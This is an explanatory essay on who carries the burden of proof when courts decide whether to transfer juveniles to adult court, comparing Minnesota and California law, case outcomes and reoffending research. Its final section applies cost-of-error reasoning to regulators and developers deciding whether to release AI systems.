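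If the robbery had happened in December, when Leo was 15, the prosecutor would have carried the burden of proof. The judge would have seen only a 35% chance that juvenile court did not serve public safety, so Leo would have stayed in juvenile court. The table shows how the burden and the standard interact, first for Leo and then for a weaker case that the judge puts at 40%. Minnesota uses the rules in the first and last rows.

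| Who has the burden | Standard of proof | Leo (65%) | Weaker case (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young person | Clear and convincing (75%) | Adult court | Adult court |
| Young person | More likely than not | Juvenile court | Adult court |
| Prosecutor | More likely than not | Juvenile court | Adult court |
| Prosecutor | Clear and convincing (75%) | Juvenile court | Juvenile court |

Leo loses because he bears the burden of proof and must meet a standard higher than "more likely than not." Under the lower standard, he would have won even with the burden on him. A state that adopts a presumption but keeps the lower standard therefore makes a much smaller change than Minnesota did.

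According to OJJDP, four states in 1997 required a young person to overcome a presumption with clear and convincing evidence. The number for presumptive waiver may have been slightly lower, because elsewhere in the survey the same count also includes young people seeking to return from adult court. The other presumptive states set a lighter burden.

An appeal would probably not help Leo. Minnesota's appellate judges overturn a certification decision only for a clear error in the findings or an abuse of discretion. The Minnesota Court of Appeals applied that test in another 17-year-old's case and upheld the transfer because he had not rebutted the presumption. A judge who put Leo's chances at 80% might have been just as unlikely to be reversed, so the outcome depends heavily on how one judge reads the evidence.

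### How many states still use it

The number of states with presumptive waiver fell from 16 in 1999 to 12 in 2019. The total was 15 in both 1997 and 2009, but by 2009 the list had gained Maine and lost Arizona. California was on both lists and has since ended its presumption.

The 2019 figure may be out of date because it doesn't reflect any laws passed or repealed since then. It was still the latest available when Hockenberry published it in 2023, and a law student's article in the *Minnesota Law Review* repeated it in 2026.

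Illinois greatly narrowed its presumption in 2016 but still counts as a presumptive waiver state. The presumption had covered the state's most serious class of felonies below murder, some firearm offences and some drug offences. The legislature removed that list and left only a narrow gang-related category, as the Illinois State Bar Association's *Juvenile offenders in the adult system* (2016) explains. It also abolished mandatory transfer. Previously, a juvenile with an earlier felony faced mandatory transfer for a gang-related forcible felony, even if the earlier felony was not forcible. For some defendants, the presumption was therefore a concession, because it gave them a fitness hearing they would not have had before, though they would probably lose it.

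Illinois has kept the presumption in transfer cases but has since reversed a related one for blended sentences. Under current law, a prosecutor who wants a blended sentence needs only to show probable cause, and the young person must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that an adult sentence would be inappropriate. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0784*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, instead requires clear and convincing evidence that an adult sentence may be appropriate before the case can proceed toward a blended sentence. The act also requires courts to presume that a suspended adult sentence should take effect if the young person commits a new forcible felony.

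Minnesota has considered a broader repeal. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 3904* (2024), a bill introduced in February, would have abolished the presumption and required the prosecutor to prove the case for adult court every time. It would also have raised the minimum age for certification from 14 to 16, removed the extra weight given to the seriousness of the offense and prior record, and required judges to consider maturity, childhood trauma and scientific evidence on brain development. The 2024 edition of the statutes still contains the presumption.

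### Is it constitutional to shift the burden?

Defendants have argued that a presumption in favour of adult court violates due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. They say that if the state seeks to expose a young person to much harsher punishment, it should have to justify doing so. The argument has some support in *Kent*, which required a real hearing, and *Winship*, which required the state to prove delinquency beyond a reasonable doubt.

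The usual answer to the due-process objection is that a transfer hearing chooses a court and does not decide guilt. After a transfer, the prosecutor must still prove every element of the crime beyond a reasonable doubt. Legislatures created juvenile courts and can decide who has access to them. The Minnesota Court of Appeals rejected a due-process challenge to the state's presumption in *In re Welfare of L.J.S.* (1995). The U.S. Supreme Court has not ruled on presumptive waiver.

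Two Supreme Court decisions on mental fitness to stand trial offer a useful comparison. In *Medina v. California* (1992), the court allowed a state to make defendants prove that they were more likely than not unfit. Four years later, in *Cooper v. Oklahoma*, it struck down a rule that required clear and convincing evidence, because the rule let the state try people who were probably unfit. By analogy, it may be acceptable to put the burden of proof on a young person but not to require clear and convincing evidence, as Minnesota and Illinois do. Under that standard, Leo went to adult court even though the judge thought he probably belonged in juvenile court.

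The analogy has a serious weakness, because the Constitution itself forbids trying someone who is mentally unfit, whereas access to juvenile court comes from state law. A state that could abolish its juvenile courts can presumably set a high standard for entering them. But *Kent* required fair procedure for a benefit that also came from a statute, so creating a benefit does not entitle a legislature to take it away by whatever procedure it chooses.

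A newer argument relies on the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The Supreme Court has barred the death penalty for crimes committed under 18 and mandatory life sentences without parole for juveniles, citing young people's lesser culpability and greater capacity for change. In *Waging the Battle for Society's Soul*, Knutson (2026) argues that the same reasoning should invalidate mandatory waiver and the harsher kinds of presumptive waiver, because they allow too little consideration of the individual.

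However, the rulings concern sentences, and a transfer order does not impose one. A young person in adult court may be acquitted or receive a short sentence. In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the Supreme Court also declined to require a separate finding that a juvenile is permanently incorrigible before a sentence of life without parole. If a state can impose that sentence without such a finding, it is hard to see why it must make one before choosing a court. Knutson replies that *Jones* changed the required procedure but not the principle that juveniles are less culpable.

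Knutson's criticism also fits mandatory waiver better than presumptive waiver. Knutson calls both a "one-size-fits-all" approach, yet judges in Minnesota and Illinois must hear individual evidence before they rule. The stronger complaint against those two laws is that a young person can present good individual evidence and still lose. Lowering the standard of proof would largely address that complaint without requiring a court to hold every presumption unconstitutional.

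### Proving fitness without confessing

The burden also creates a problem for the privilege against self-incrimination, which the Supreme Court extended to delinquency cases in In re Gault (1967). Much of the best evidence of fitness comes from the young person's own account of the offence. A psychologist will want to know why it happened and whether the defendant feels remorse. In Minnesota, a lawyer who wants to show that the client had little part in the planning may have to concede that the client was there.

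The prosecution faces no such choice, and it can benefit from what the young person reveals. In a second-degree murder case before the Minnesota Court of Appeals in 2012, the state had called a probation officer and a psychologist at a two-day certification hearing. Both had interviewed the defendant after the shooting, and the probation officer recommended trial as an adult.

In *R.H. v. State* (1989), the Alaska Court of Appeals held that a court could not compel a young person to undergo a psychiatric examination for a waiver hearing. The right to refuse to talk helps most when the prosecutor has the burden of proof, because the defence can stay silent and argue that the state's evidence is too weak. When waiver is presumed, the young person must rebut the presumption, and silence may leave them with too little evidence to do so.

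One remedy is to let the young person speak but limit how prosecutors can use the statements. Under Minnesota's rules, prosecutors cannot use anything the young person discloses to the examiner during a court-ordered study "as evidence or the source of evidence" at a later trial. For example, they may not use a confession to find the weapon. The rule refers only to disclosures to the examiner, so it is unclear how far it would protect a young person who testified at the hearing.

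California's Supreme Court reached a similar result through case law. In *Bryan v. Superior Court* (1972), it barred prosecutors from using statements made for a fitness hearing as part of their case at a later trial. It preserved that protection in *Ramona R. v. Superior Court* (1985), after voters had relaxed the state's rules of evidence. Without the protection, a young person would have to choose between giving up a good argument for juvenile court and supplying prosecutors with evidence for a conviction. The court limited the protection in *People v. Macias* (1997), which lets prosecutors use the statements to challenge a defendant who testifies differently at trial.

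These limits help a defendant who is willing to admit the offence much more than one who denies it. Minnesota's appellate courts presume guilt at a certification hearing, so even an innocent defendant has to argue about treatment as though the accusation were true. A psychologist may see the denial as a sign that treatment will fail.

In 2009, Pennsylvania prosecutors accused 11-year-old Jordan Brown of shooting his father's pregnant fiancée. Pennsylvania excludes murder from juvenile court whatever the defendant's age, so the case began in adult court. Brown asked for a reverse waiver to juvenile court, with the burden of proof on him. He maintained his innocence. The trial judge refused the request, relying partly on expert evidence that Brown could not be rehabilitated unless he took responsibility for the killing.

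In *Commonwealth v. Brown* (2011), the Pennsylvania Superior Court held that this reasoning violated Brown's privilege against self-incrimination. It ordered a new hearing, and the case moved to juvenile court later that year. Under the ruling, Brown still had to prove his fitness, but a judge could not count his refusal to confess against him, and he could try to prove it in other ways, such as through his behaviour in custody. The juvenile court found him delinquent in 2012, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court threw out that finding in 2018 because the evidence was insufficient. If Brown had confessed to improve his chances of reaching juvenile court, he would have admitted a crime that the state never proved.

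## What happened when California moved the burden back to prosecutors?

California comes closest to a test of moving the burden of proof. The state used to presume that certain minors belonged in adult court. It dropped that presumption in 2016 and raised the standard prosecutors must meet in 2023. Far fewer young people now go to adult court, but it is hard to say how much of the decline came from moving the burden, because several other rules changed over the same years.

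### From a presumption to a prosecutor's burden

In 1961 the legislature set 16 as the minimum age for transfer. It began to make exceptions for 14- and 15-year-olds in 1995. Voters went much further in 2000 with Proposition 21, which required prosecutors to charge some murders and sex crimes by anyone aged 14 or over directly in adult court, and let them do so for other serious offences, according to *AB 1647* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Public Safety's analysis of a recent bill.

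Minors who did get a hearing on a listed serious charge, such as robbery or rape, were presumed unfit for juvenile court unless they showed they were fit under all five criteria: their criminal sophistication, whether the juvenile system had time to rehabilitate them, their record, the success of earlier attempts at rehabilitation, and the circumstances and gravity of the offence. If a minor had an 80% chance of satisfying the judge on each criterion, and the five were independent, the chance of satisfying all five would be about 33%. The criteria overlap in practice, so the real odds would have been somewhat better.

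Proposition 57, which voters approved in November 2016, ended both the presumption and direct filing. A prosecutor who wants an adult trial must now ask a juvenile judge for a transfer and prove it is warranted. The judge weighs the five criteria together, so a grave charge or a bad record alone no longer has to decide the outcome.

At first, prosecutors only had to show that transfer was more likely than not to be right. In 2022 the legislature passed AB 2361 with no registered opposition. Starting January 1, 2023, the law raised the standard to clear and convincing evidence and required prosecutors to prove that the young person is "not amenable to rehabilitation" in the juvenile system. A judge who orders a transfer must give reasons for that finding.

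In theory, AB 2361 should matter more than the 2016 change of burden, which by itself affected only evenly balanced cases. If "clear and convincing" again means 75%, a prosecutor who could once win by showing a 51% chance that juvenile treatment would fail must now show a 75% chance. But besides moving the burden, Proposition 57 freed young people from having to win on all five criteria and gave a hearing to those whom prosecutors had been able to charge directly in adult court.

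### Two bills in 2026

Legislators tried both to raise and to lower the standard of proof in 2026, but it did not change. AB 1647, as Assembly member Bryan introduced it in January, would have required proof beyond a reasonable doubt that a minor was not amenable to rehabilitation. Bryan cancelled the first committee hearing and replaced the text in April, before any vote on it.

The version that reached the governor would instead have codified existing case law on the use of a minor's statements from a transfer hearing. The governor vetoed it on September 27, calling it "'declaratory of existing law' and therefore unnecessary," according to CalMatters' *AB 1647* (2026), a page that tracks the bill. The veto was therefore not a decision about the standard of proof.

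AB 2040 would have restored the more-likely-than-not standard, but the Assembly's public safety committee rejected it on April 14 and again a week later. CalMatters' *AB 2040* (2026) reproduces the arguments on both sides. Assembly member Macedo, the bill's author, said grieving families felt that the system was failing to hold the most violent offenders to account. The state's chief probation officers, who sponsored the bill, argued that voters had approved Proposition 57 when the lower standard applied, and that this standard had kept adult court available for serious cases.

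The probation officers have a point, since AB 2361 changed the terms on which the new system began. But Proposition 57 allowed the legislature to amend the measure by majority vote in ways that furthered its purposes. The California Supreme Court relied on that provision in 2021 when it upheld a law raising the minimum age for transfer.

The Children's Law Center of California opposed AB 2040. It argued that a high standard is most needed when a decision is uncertain and irreversible, as a transfer is.

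### What happened to the numbers

The National Center for Youth Law's *Youth Prosecuted as Adults in California* (2017) covers the last years of the old system. Between 2010 and 2016, 1,442 young people had a transfer hearing, and judges sent 1,024 of them (71%) to adult court. Prosecutors filed another 3,955 cases directly in adult court. Direct filing accounted for 79% of the minors who reached adult court, and changing the burden of proof at transfer hearings could not have helped these minors because they never had one.

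In 2024, probation departments reported 24 hearings, and judges ordered transfer in five (21%). The following year, under the same standard, judges ordered transfer in ten of 23 hearings (43%), according to the California Department of Justice's *Juvenile Justice in California 2025*. With so few cases, a swing of that size could be chance, so the earlier drop from 71% to 21% may overstate the effect of the new rules.

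The 71% is also a misleading baseline because it averages seven years in which the rate was already falling. Judges transferred 81% of the young people who had hearings in 2010 and 56% in 2015, the last full year of the old rules.

The table gives the main figures. Calendar-year counts come from the state justice department, and fiscal-year counts (July to June) come from the Office of Youth and Community Restoration, the state agency that oversees the counties' youth justice work.

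| Period | Burden and standard | Hearings | Transfers | Share transferred | Direct filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Young person, where the presumption applied | 321 | 260 | 81% | 716 |
| 2015 | Young person, where the presumption applied | 136 | 76 | 56% | 492 |
| 2021 | Prosecutor, more likely than not | 78 | 28 | 36% | None |
| 2021–22 | Prosecutor, more likely than not | 102 | 48 | 47% | None |
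| 2022–23 | Prosecutor, standard rose halfway through | 117 | 35 | 30% | None |
| 2023–24 | Prosecutor, clear and convincing | 130 | 50 | 38% | None |
| 2024 | Prosecutor, clear and convincing | 24 | 5 | 21% | None |
| 2025 | Prosecutor, clear and convincing | 23 | 10 | 43% | None |

The two official counts are hard to reconcile. The youth office counted 130 hearings in the year to June 2024, more than five times the justice department's figure for calendar 2024. The six-month offset between the periods can hardly explain such a large gap. One possible reason is that the justice department's system includes only juveniles whose final outcome the county has reported.

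Adult court records suggest that the higher count is closer to the truth. The California Department of Justice logged 89 final outcomes for young people in adult court in 2024 (*Juvenile Justice in California*, 2025) and 95 in 2025. Its hearing data show only 15 transfers in those two years. Some of the 184 cases must have begun much earlier, so this is only a rough check.

By either count, prosecution of minors as adults has become rare. Between 2010 and 2016, an average of about 711 young people a year reached adult court, by direct filing or transfer. The youth office's highest annual count since then is 50.

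The effect of AB 2361 is much less clear. From 2021–22, the last full year under the lower standard, to 2023–24, the share of hearings that ended in transfer fell from 47% to 38%, but the number of transfers rose from 48 to 50. With groups this small, the nine-point difference could also be due to chance.

### Why the figures do not isolate the burden

Youth crime was falling long before the reforms. California Courts (2025), a set of slides for a court committee, shows referrals to probation declining between 2007 and 2021. Judicial transfers have also fallen nationally since 1994, while only a few states were dropping a presumption. California would probably have sent fewer young people to adult court even if it had kept its old rules.

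The state also changed who could face a hearing. A 2018 law raised the minimum age for transfer from 14 to 16, except for people caught only after the juvenile court's authority had ended. The end of direct filing also brought some of the gravest cases into the hearings, which prosecutors had previously bypassed by taking those cases straight to adult court. Both changes would tend to raise the share of hearings that end in transfer, so they may hide part of the effect of the new burden.

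Prosecutors can hide more of the effect of a higher standard by choosing different cases. Suppose a prosecutor seeks 100 transfers a year under an easy standard and wins 70. When the standard rises, she drops the 50 weakest requests and wins 35 of the other 50. Her success rate is still 70%, even though the new standard has halved the number of transfers. The number of transfers is therefore a better measure than the success rate, but it also depends on how much serious crime there is.

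A new prosecutor can have a large effect even when the law stays the same. ABC7 News' *Concerns raised after increase in minors being petitioned for adult court* cites a local oversight commission's figures showing that three young people in Alameda County were transferred to adult court between 2014 and 2023. Within six months of a new district attorney taking office, six transfer requests were pending.

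The alternatives to adult court changed too. California closed its state youth prisons in June 2023 and left counties to hold young people with serious offences in secure local facilities. Commitments to those facilities rose from 237 in 2021–22 to 386 in 2023–24, according to CalHHS (2025), the state's health and human services agency. Judges have less reason to order a transfer when they trust the local facility. California's juvenile courts can also keep authority over a young person until 23, or 25 for the most serious offences, which leaves more time for treatment than the usual limit of 21.

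Some of the recent hearings were repeats. AB 2361 applied to cases that were not yet final, so courts had to reconsider some transfers to adult court that they had already ordered. The recent counts may therefore mix new cases with old ones.

Transfer counts also leave out young people who were affected by the law but never had a hearing. The Center on Juvenile and Criminal Justice's *Youth Prosecuted as Adults in CA 2017* (2017), another edition of the 2017 study, notes that prosecutors can still use the threat of adult court. A 16-year-old might accept a harsh outcome in juvenile court to avoid a transfer request. A higher burden should weaken that threat, but hearing data would not show the change.

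The best comparison for the 2016 change is probably between 2015 and 2021, because the justice department supplied both counts and the stricter standard had not yet taken effect. The share transferred fell from 56% to 36%. That fits the idea that moving the burden mattered, but the pandemic and the new minimum age came in the same period. The fall in the total number of adult prosecutions is easier to explain, because most of those cases had come through direct filing, which Proposition 57 abolished.

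### Two cases under the higher standard

The standard's effect is clearer in individual cases. The California Court of Appeal's *In re O.F.* (2026) concerns a boy who joined a street gang at 14. By 16 he had a record that included an armed robbery and had run away from a residential camp within three days of arriving. Prosecutors allege that in November 2019 he took part with two adult gang members in the fatal shooting of two boys, aged 14 and 11.

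He then spent more than two years in juvenile hall while the court considered whether to transfer him. He finished high school, started college courses and came second in a county competition for youth poet laureate. He also attacked a boy from a rival gang, admitted he was to blame, and became friends with him after mediation. Every witness who knew him praised his progress.

Both probation officers who assessed O.F. thought the juvenile system had enough time to rehabilitate him, yet both recommended adult court. The first wrote her report in August 2020, nearly four years after Proposition 57 repealed the presumption. She later admitted that she had followed outdated instructions, which still applied the presumption by requiring a recommendation for adult court if a minor failed one of the five criteria.

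The juvenile judge ordered the transfer in November 2022. AB 2361 had not yet taken effect, but he expected it to apply and said that the prosecution had met the higher standard. He found that all five criteria favoured adult court. He concluded that there was not enough time, relying on the fight and on a social worker's remark that O.F. was still in the early or middle part of the process.

The Court of Appeal reversed the order on March 13, 2026, in a published opinion, which lawyers can cite as precedent. The court said that clear and convincing evidence must be "so clear as to leave no substantial doubt." The social worker had actually testified that O.F. could be rehabilitated by 25, and the prosecution had called no expert to contradict her. The judges thought the way O.F. made peace after the fight was better evidence of his prospects than the fight itself.

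Under the old presumption, O.F. would have had to prove himself fit on every criterion, including the gravity of two killings. A more-likely-than-not standard might have supported the transfer even with the burden on the prosecutor. He had reoffended after several programmes, and good behaviour in a locked building is weak evidence of how someone will behave outside it. Under the higher standard, that doubt about his future counted in his favour. In Minnesota he might have had no transfer hearing, because 16-year-olds charged with first-degree murder go directly to adult court.

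The standard was only one reason for the reversal. A law that took effect in 2024 requires judges to give weight to factors such as childhood trauma and pressure from adults, which they had previously been free to disregard. The appeal court found that the juvenile judge had not properly considered several of these factors. It also criticised the judge for saying that O.F. had fired at the victims when there was no evidence that O.F. had fired a gun.

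The court's definition of "amenable" also helped O.F. The court relied on a dictionary and asked whether he was willing to accept treatment that would restore him to a constructive place in society. A prosecutor could object that a young person may be willing to accept treatment and still be dangerous when it ends. The separate criterion about time partly addresses that concern, but willingness is easier to show than eventual success.

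The reversal sent O.F.'s case back for a new hearing, at which the judge can hear fresh evidence and could order a transfer again. In November 2022, the juvenile court had five years and two months before its authority over him ended. By the time he won his appeal, it had less than two years. An appeal over the burden of proof can therefore use up much of the treatment time a young person is seeking, even if he wins.

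The California Court of Appeal reached the opposite result in *In re Miguel R.* (2024), which comes close to an experiment because a judge assessed the same young person under both standards. Miguel was 17 when, according to prosecutors, he shot and killed a man during a street robbery. The juvenile court ordered his transfer in 2022 under the lower standard. After AB 2361 took effect, it held a second hearing under the higher standard and ordered the transfer again, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision.

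The higher standard did affect how the judge weighed the evidence. He found that the prosecution had not shown that Miguel's short record favoured adult court. He also called the evidence "simply insufficient" to decide whether the juvenile system had time to rehabilitate Miguel, who was by then 21. But he concluded from the other three criteria that Miguel was not amenable to treatment. The prosecutor has to prove that overall conclusion but doesn't have to win on every criterion.

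Miguel's alleged crime was no worse than O.F.'s, but their conduct in custody was very different. Staff had recorded seven incidents of assaultive behaviour by Miguel in juvenile hall, and he had once told a staff member, "I kill people. So what?" At the second hearing, three probation officers testified for the prosecution and nobody testified for him. A high standard of proof protects a young person most when there is good evidence of change, and someone on the young person's side usually has to gather that evidence even if the law puts the burden on prosecutors.

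### Racial disparities

The racial gap in transfers remained after the burden moved. At hearings between 2006 and 2016, judges transferred 47% of white young people, 73% of Black young people and 75% of Latino young people, according to the National Center for Youth Law. At hearings in 2025, they transferred all three Black young people, seven of the 18 Hispanic young people and neither of the two white young people.

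The 2025 numbers are far too small to prove anything by themselves, but the youth office's larger counts show a similar pattern. Black young people make up about 5% of California's youth population but accounted for 23% of transfers over the three years to June 2024. Their share rose from 17% in the first two years to 36% in the third, the first full year under the higher standard. The 36% represents about 18 of 50 transfers, so a few decisions in one or two counties could have caused much of the increase.

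None of these figures adjusts for the seriousness of the charge or the young person's record. They also cannot separate judges' decisions from prosecutors' choices about which cases to bring. A higher standard makes each hearing harder for prosecutors to win, but it does not determine which young people they try to transfer.

Location made a large difference under the old system too. Between 2010 and 2016, Kings County prosecuted about 279 of every 100,000 young people aged 14 to 17 as adults, while San Francisco prosecuted seven. Differences in crime are unlikely to explain all of this fortyfold gap. Direct filing left most of the choice to county prosecutors, who still decide when to request a hearing.

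### Does adult court reduce reoffending?

Supporters of easier transfer often argue that it protects the public. That claim is hard to test because prosecutors and judges select the more serious cases for adult court. If young people tried there later commit more crimes than those kept in juvenile court, adult court may not be the cause.

Jeffrey Fagan (1996) avoided much of this problem by comparing two neighbouring states. In the early 1980s New York tried many 15- and 16-year-olds accused of robbery or burglary as adults, while New Jersey kept similar cases in juvenile court. Fagan followed about 800 of these teenagers from comparable counties. Police later rearrested roughly three-quarters of the New York robbery group and two-thirds of the New Jersey one. He found no clear difference in rearrest between the burglary groups.

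McGowan and colleagues (2007) reviewed studies of this kind for the Task Force on Community Preventive Services, an independent panel that works with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In the median estimate, transfer increased later violent or other crime by about 34%, which would raise a 30% rearrest rate to about 40%. The panel recommended against transfer as a way to reduce violence. It found too little evidence to judge whether transfer laws deter other young people from offending.

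In *Juvenile Transfer and the Specific Deterrence Hypothesis*, Zane, Welsh and Mears (2016) combined nine comparisons in a meta-analysis and found no statistically significant average effect of transfer on reoffending. The results varied considerably, and transfer appeared to increase reoffending in some places and reduce it in others.

Advocates sometimes claim more than this evidence supports. A defence expert in O.F.'s case testified that young people in the adult system are "twice as likely to reoffend," which is well above even the 2007 estimate. The research gives good reason to doubt that transfer usually reduces reoffending. It is less informative about the crimes that a long sentence prevents while the person is in prison, which may be what the public cares about most after a killing.

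These studies also average the effect across everyone in the adult group, including people whose transfer was never in serious doubt. The burden of proof changes the outcome only in contested cases such as O.F.'s. Adult court could affect the young people in those cases differently, and the averages do not show whether the effect is better or worse.

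## What should decide who carries the burden?

Minnesota and California hold very similar transfer hearings, but in many serious cases they put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Courts have no formula for deciding which side should carry it, and Justice Stevens (2005) wrote in *Schaffer v. Weast*, a special education case, that "no single principle or rule solves all cases". Legal and economic writers mostly rely on four considerations: how much harm each kind of error does, what is usually true in cases of that type, who has the evidence, and how each rule would change people's behaviour.

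### The cost of each kind of error

The U.S. Supreme Court explained how errors bear on the standard of proof in *Addington v. Texas* (1979). Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely after his arrest for threatening her. He conceded that he was mentally ill but denied being dangerous. Two psychiatrists testified that he probably was dangerous, and the trial court committed him. The Texas Supreme Court upheld the commitment, holding that the state only had to show that its case was more likely true than not.

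The U.S. Supreme Court thought that standard too low. A standard of proof "allocate[s] the risk of error", it wrote, and someone facing indefinite confinement should not share that risk equally with the state when he has much more to lose. But the court declined to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Psychiatrists can rarely be that certain about future danger, so the state might never meet the standard, and people who badly needed treatment would go without it. Doctors and relatives could also get a mistaken commitment corrected later. The court set clear and convincing evidence as the minimum.

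The opinion does not explain how to calculate the right standard. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012, *Yale Law Journal*) treats the question as one of costs and benefits. Most of the article concerns penalties for past acts, but one part deals with licensing, where an official decides whether to allow a future act. A release decision fits that description, and a transfer decision partly does.

The licensing analysis can be simplified to one line of algebra. Let *p* be the probability that an AI system would be dangerous at a particular release tier, *H* the net harm of wrongly releasing it there, and *B* the benefit lost by wrongly restricting it. *H* is net because even a dangerous system does some good, which Kaplow subtracts from the harm.

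- Releasing the system is a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected loss is *pH*.
- Restricting the system is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*B*.

Restriction is better when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as saying:

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

| Cost of the two errors | Restrict if the chance of danger exceeds | What this means for the burden |
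|---|---|---|
| A wrong release is nine times as bad (*H* = 9*B*) | 10% | The developer must show that the system is at least 90% likely to be safe |
| Both are equally bad (*H* = *B*) | 50% | The burden matters only when the evidence is evenly balanced |
| A wrong restriction is nine times as bad (*B* = 9*H*) | 90% | The regulator must show that the system is more than 90% likely to be dangerous |

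The formula therefore settles the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof together. A low threshold puts a heavy burden on the developer, and a high one puts a heavy burden on the regulator. The more-likely-than-not standard of ordinary civil trials is right only if both errors are equally harmful, which Kaplow thinks would be a coincidence. In his example of a driving test, an examiner should be much surer about an applicant who will carry hazardous substances than about one who wants an ordinary licence.

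High stakes alone do not justify a stricter rule, because the threshold stays the same if the harm *H* and the benefit *B* both double. A more capable AI system may do more harm and also more good, so anyone who wants a heavier burden on its developer has to argue that the harm grows faster than the benefit.

Both quantities also depend on what would happen otherwise. If people can already download an equally capable model, publishing another one may add little harm and little benefit.

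The percentages are more precise than any real decision-maker can be. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Addington* that it knew of no study comparing how juries apply the three standards. The formula is most useful for working out what a rule assumes about the two errors.

### What is usually true in such cases

Past experience with similar cases should affect the estimate of *p*. Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. A system that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous if one system in ten is dangerous, and about an 18% chance if half are. With a threshold of 10%, a regulator should allow the release in the first case and refuse it in the second, even though the test results are the same.

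Many lawyers are uneasy about using such background rates against an individual. Kaplow thinks this unease would be harmful in licensing decisions, just as a doctor would misread a patient's test by ignoring how common the disease is. The unease is more justified in juvenile court. A 16-year-old can fairly object to being sent to adult court because of what other teenagers charged with robbery went on to do, and his complaint is stronger than that of a company whose product has to wait.

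Background rates are also a poor defence of a presumption like Minnesota's, because the judge already counts a gun charge against the young person when estimating the danger. A legislature needs another reason to let the charge shift the burden as well. It might think judges tend to underrate the danger, or that a wrong decision does more harm in gun cases.

### Who can produce the evidence

Who should bring the evidence is a separate question from how sure the decision-maker must be. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) shows this with a negligence case in which both sides have the same perfectly reliable evidence, such as a video. Suppose everyone expects the court to rule for the plaintiff if nobody plays the video. The defendant will play it if it clears him, so if he doesn't, the court can infer that it shows he was negligent. That inference holds whether the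 law requires the court to be 1% sure or 99% sure.

In Hay and Spier's model, the duty to produce evidence should go to the side with the lower expected cost of doing so. Expected cost here is the cost of producing the evidence multiplied by the chance that the side is right, since a party that knows it is wrong will not try to produce it. Hay and Spier use this reasoning to explain why American taxpayers, who have the records, usually have to support their own figures when the tax authority challenges them in court.

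Who should produce the evidence depends on how often each side would have to do so, as well as on who has better access to it. Suppose that one proposed AI release in ten is dangerous, that showing a system is safe costs its developer $1 million, and that showing it is dangerous costs a regulator $5 million. If the developer must produce the evidence, it does so for the nine safe releases in ten, at an average of $900,000 per proposed release. If the regulator must, it does so only for the one dangerous release in ten, at an average of $500,000. On these figures the regulator should produce the evidence, even though its evidence costs five times as much.

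However, the model assumes that both sides already know what the evidence shows. An outside regulator usually does not, so it would have to investigate every release at $5 million each, which makes it much cheaper to put the burden on the developer. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) write in *Catastrophic Liability* that AI companies' testing and safety practices are often opaque, and that this leaves the checking largely to the companies and the evaluators they hire.

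A law can also address unequal access to information by requiring disclosure, without moving the burden of persuasion, as in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005). The parents of Brian Schaffer, who had learning disabilities, challenged the school district's plan for him and sought the cost of a private school. An administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a court moved the burden to the district, the same judge reconsidered, found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents.

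A federal appeals court then returned the burden to the parents, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed, because the parents were the ones asking for relief. Their most plausible argument, according to the Supreme Court, was that the district knew far more than they did. The Court rejected it because the law already let parents see the school's records and obtain an independent evaluation. Similarly, the objection that a regulator knows too little to carry the burden would be less persuasive if the regulator had full access to a developer's test results and the staff to understand them.

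### What each rule encourages people to do

If a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer may be better off not testing for danger, because a company that never checks whether its model can help someone make a weapon has no incriminating result to hand over. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, gaps in its testing count against it, so it has a reason to test early and to build systems that are easier to assess.

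The same rule can discourage useful work. Kaplow notes that the prospect of refusal affects investment long before anyone applies for permission, as in drug development. The projects that companies abandon include worthwhile ones as well as harmful ones.

The economic paper *Preponderance of Evidence* offers a better defence of the more-likely-than-not standard than lawyers usually give. It finds that this standard, combined with ordinary rules on admissible evidence, gives people the strongest incentive to take care when courts have imperfect evidence of what they did. But the paper is about negligence, where a court decides after an accident whether someone was careful enough, so its result does not show that 50% is the right threshold for allowing a risky activity.

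Kaplow suggests that a heavy burden of proof on the government is especially valuable where officials might use the law against political opponents. This argument is old in criminal justice, and it also counts against putting the whole burden on AI developers. A regulator that can block a release until it is satisfied has considerable power over a company whose owners or products the government dislikes. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that danger but probably not remove it.

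### Applying this to juvenile transfer

In a transfer hearing, *p* is the chance that the juvenile system will fail with this young person, *H* is the harm of wrongly keeping the case in juvenile court, and *B* is the harm of wrongly sending it to adult court.

Minnesota's rules imply very different weights for these harms. Kaplow says some people loosely equate "clear and convincing" with 75%. At that figure, a judge in a presumptive case must order transfer whenever the chance of failure exceeds 25%, which makes sense if wrongly keeping the case is three times as bad as wrongly transferring it. In other cases the prosecutor must show at least a 75% chance of failure, which makes sense if wrong transfer is three times as bad. Leo's 16th birthday therefore changed the implied ratio ninefold, though the robbery would have been the same a few months earlier. It is hard to see why the harms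 should change that much.

The seriousness of the charge is a weaker reason for a presumption than it seems. The risk that a young person will kill again raises *H*, but a murder charge also raises *B*, because the adult sentence is so long. *H* also includes only harm that adult court would have prevented. Research on reoffending suggests that this may be little more than the crimes the young person would otherwise have committed during the prison term.

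Hay's *Allocating the Burden of Proof* lists four factors that weigh against giving a party the burden: how much the party would have to spend on presenting evidence, how likely it is to be right, how much it has at stake, and how much a mistaken ruling against it would harm society. A young defendant usually has a great deal at stake and little money for experts. A mistaken transfer also harms society if it turns someone who would have done well into a long-term prisoner. The chance that the defendant is right varies with the kind of case, and a legislature might reasonably think it low for a 17-year-old with several violent offences and only months left in the juvenile system.

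Each side has better access to some of the evidence. The young person and the family know most about home life and motives. The state has the probation file and the detention records, and it pays many of the people who write the reports. Kaplow warns against assuming that the government always outspends defendants, because it has to spread its budget over many cases and some white-collar defendants outspend it. But few teenagers facing transfer can outspend the state, and a prosecutor can choose to concentrate resources on one case.

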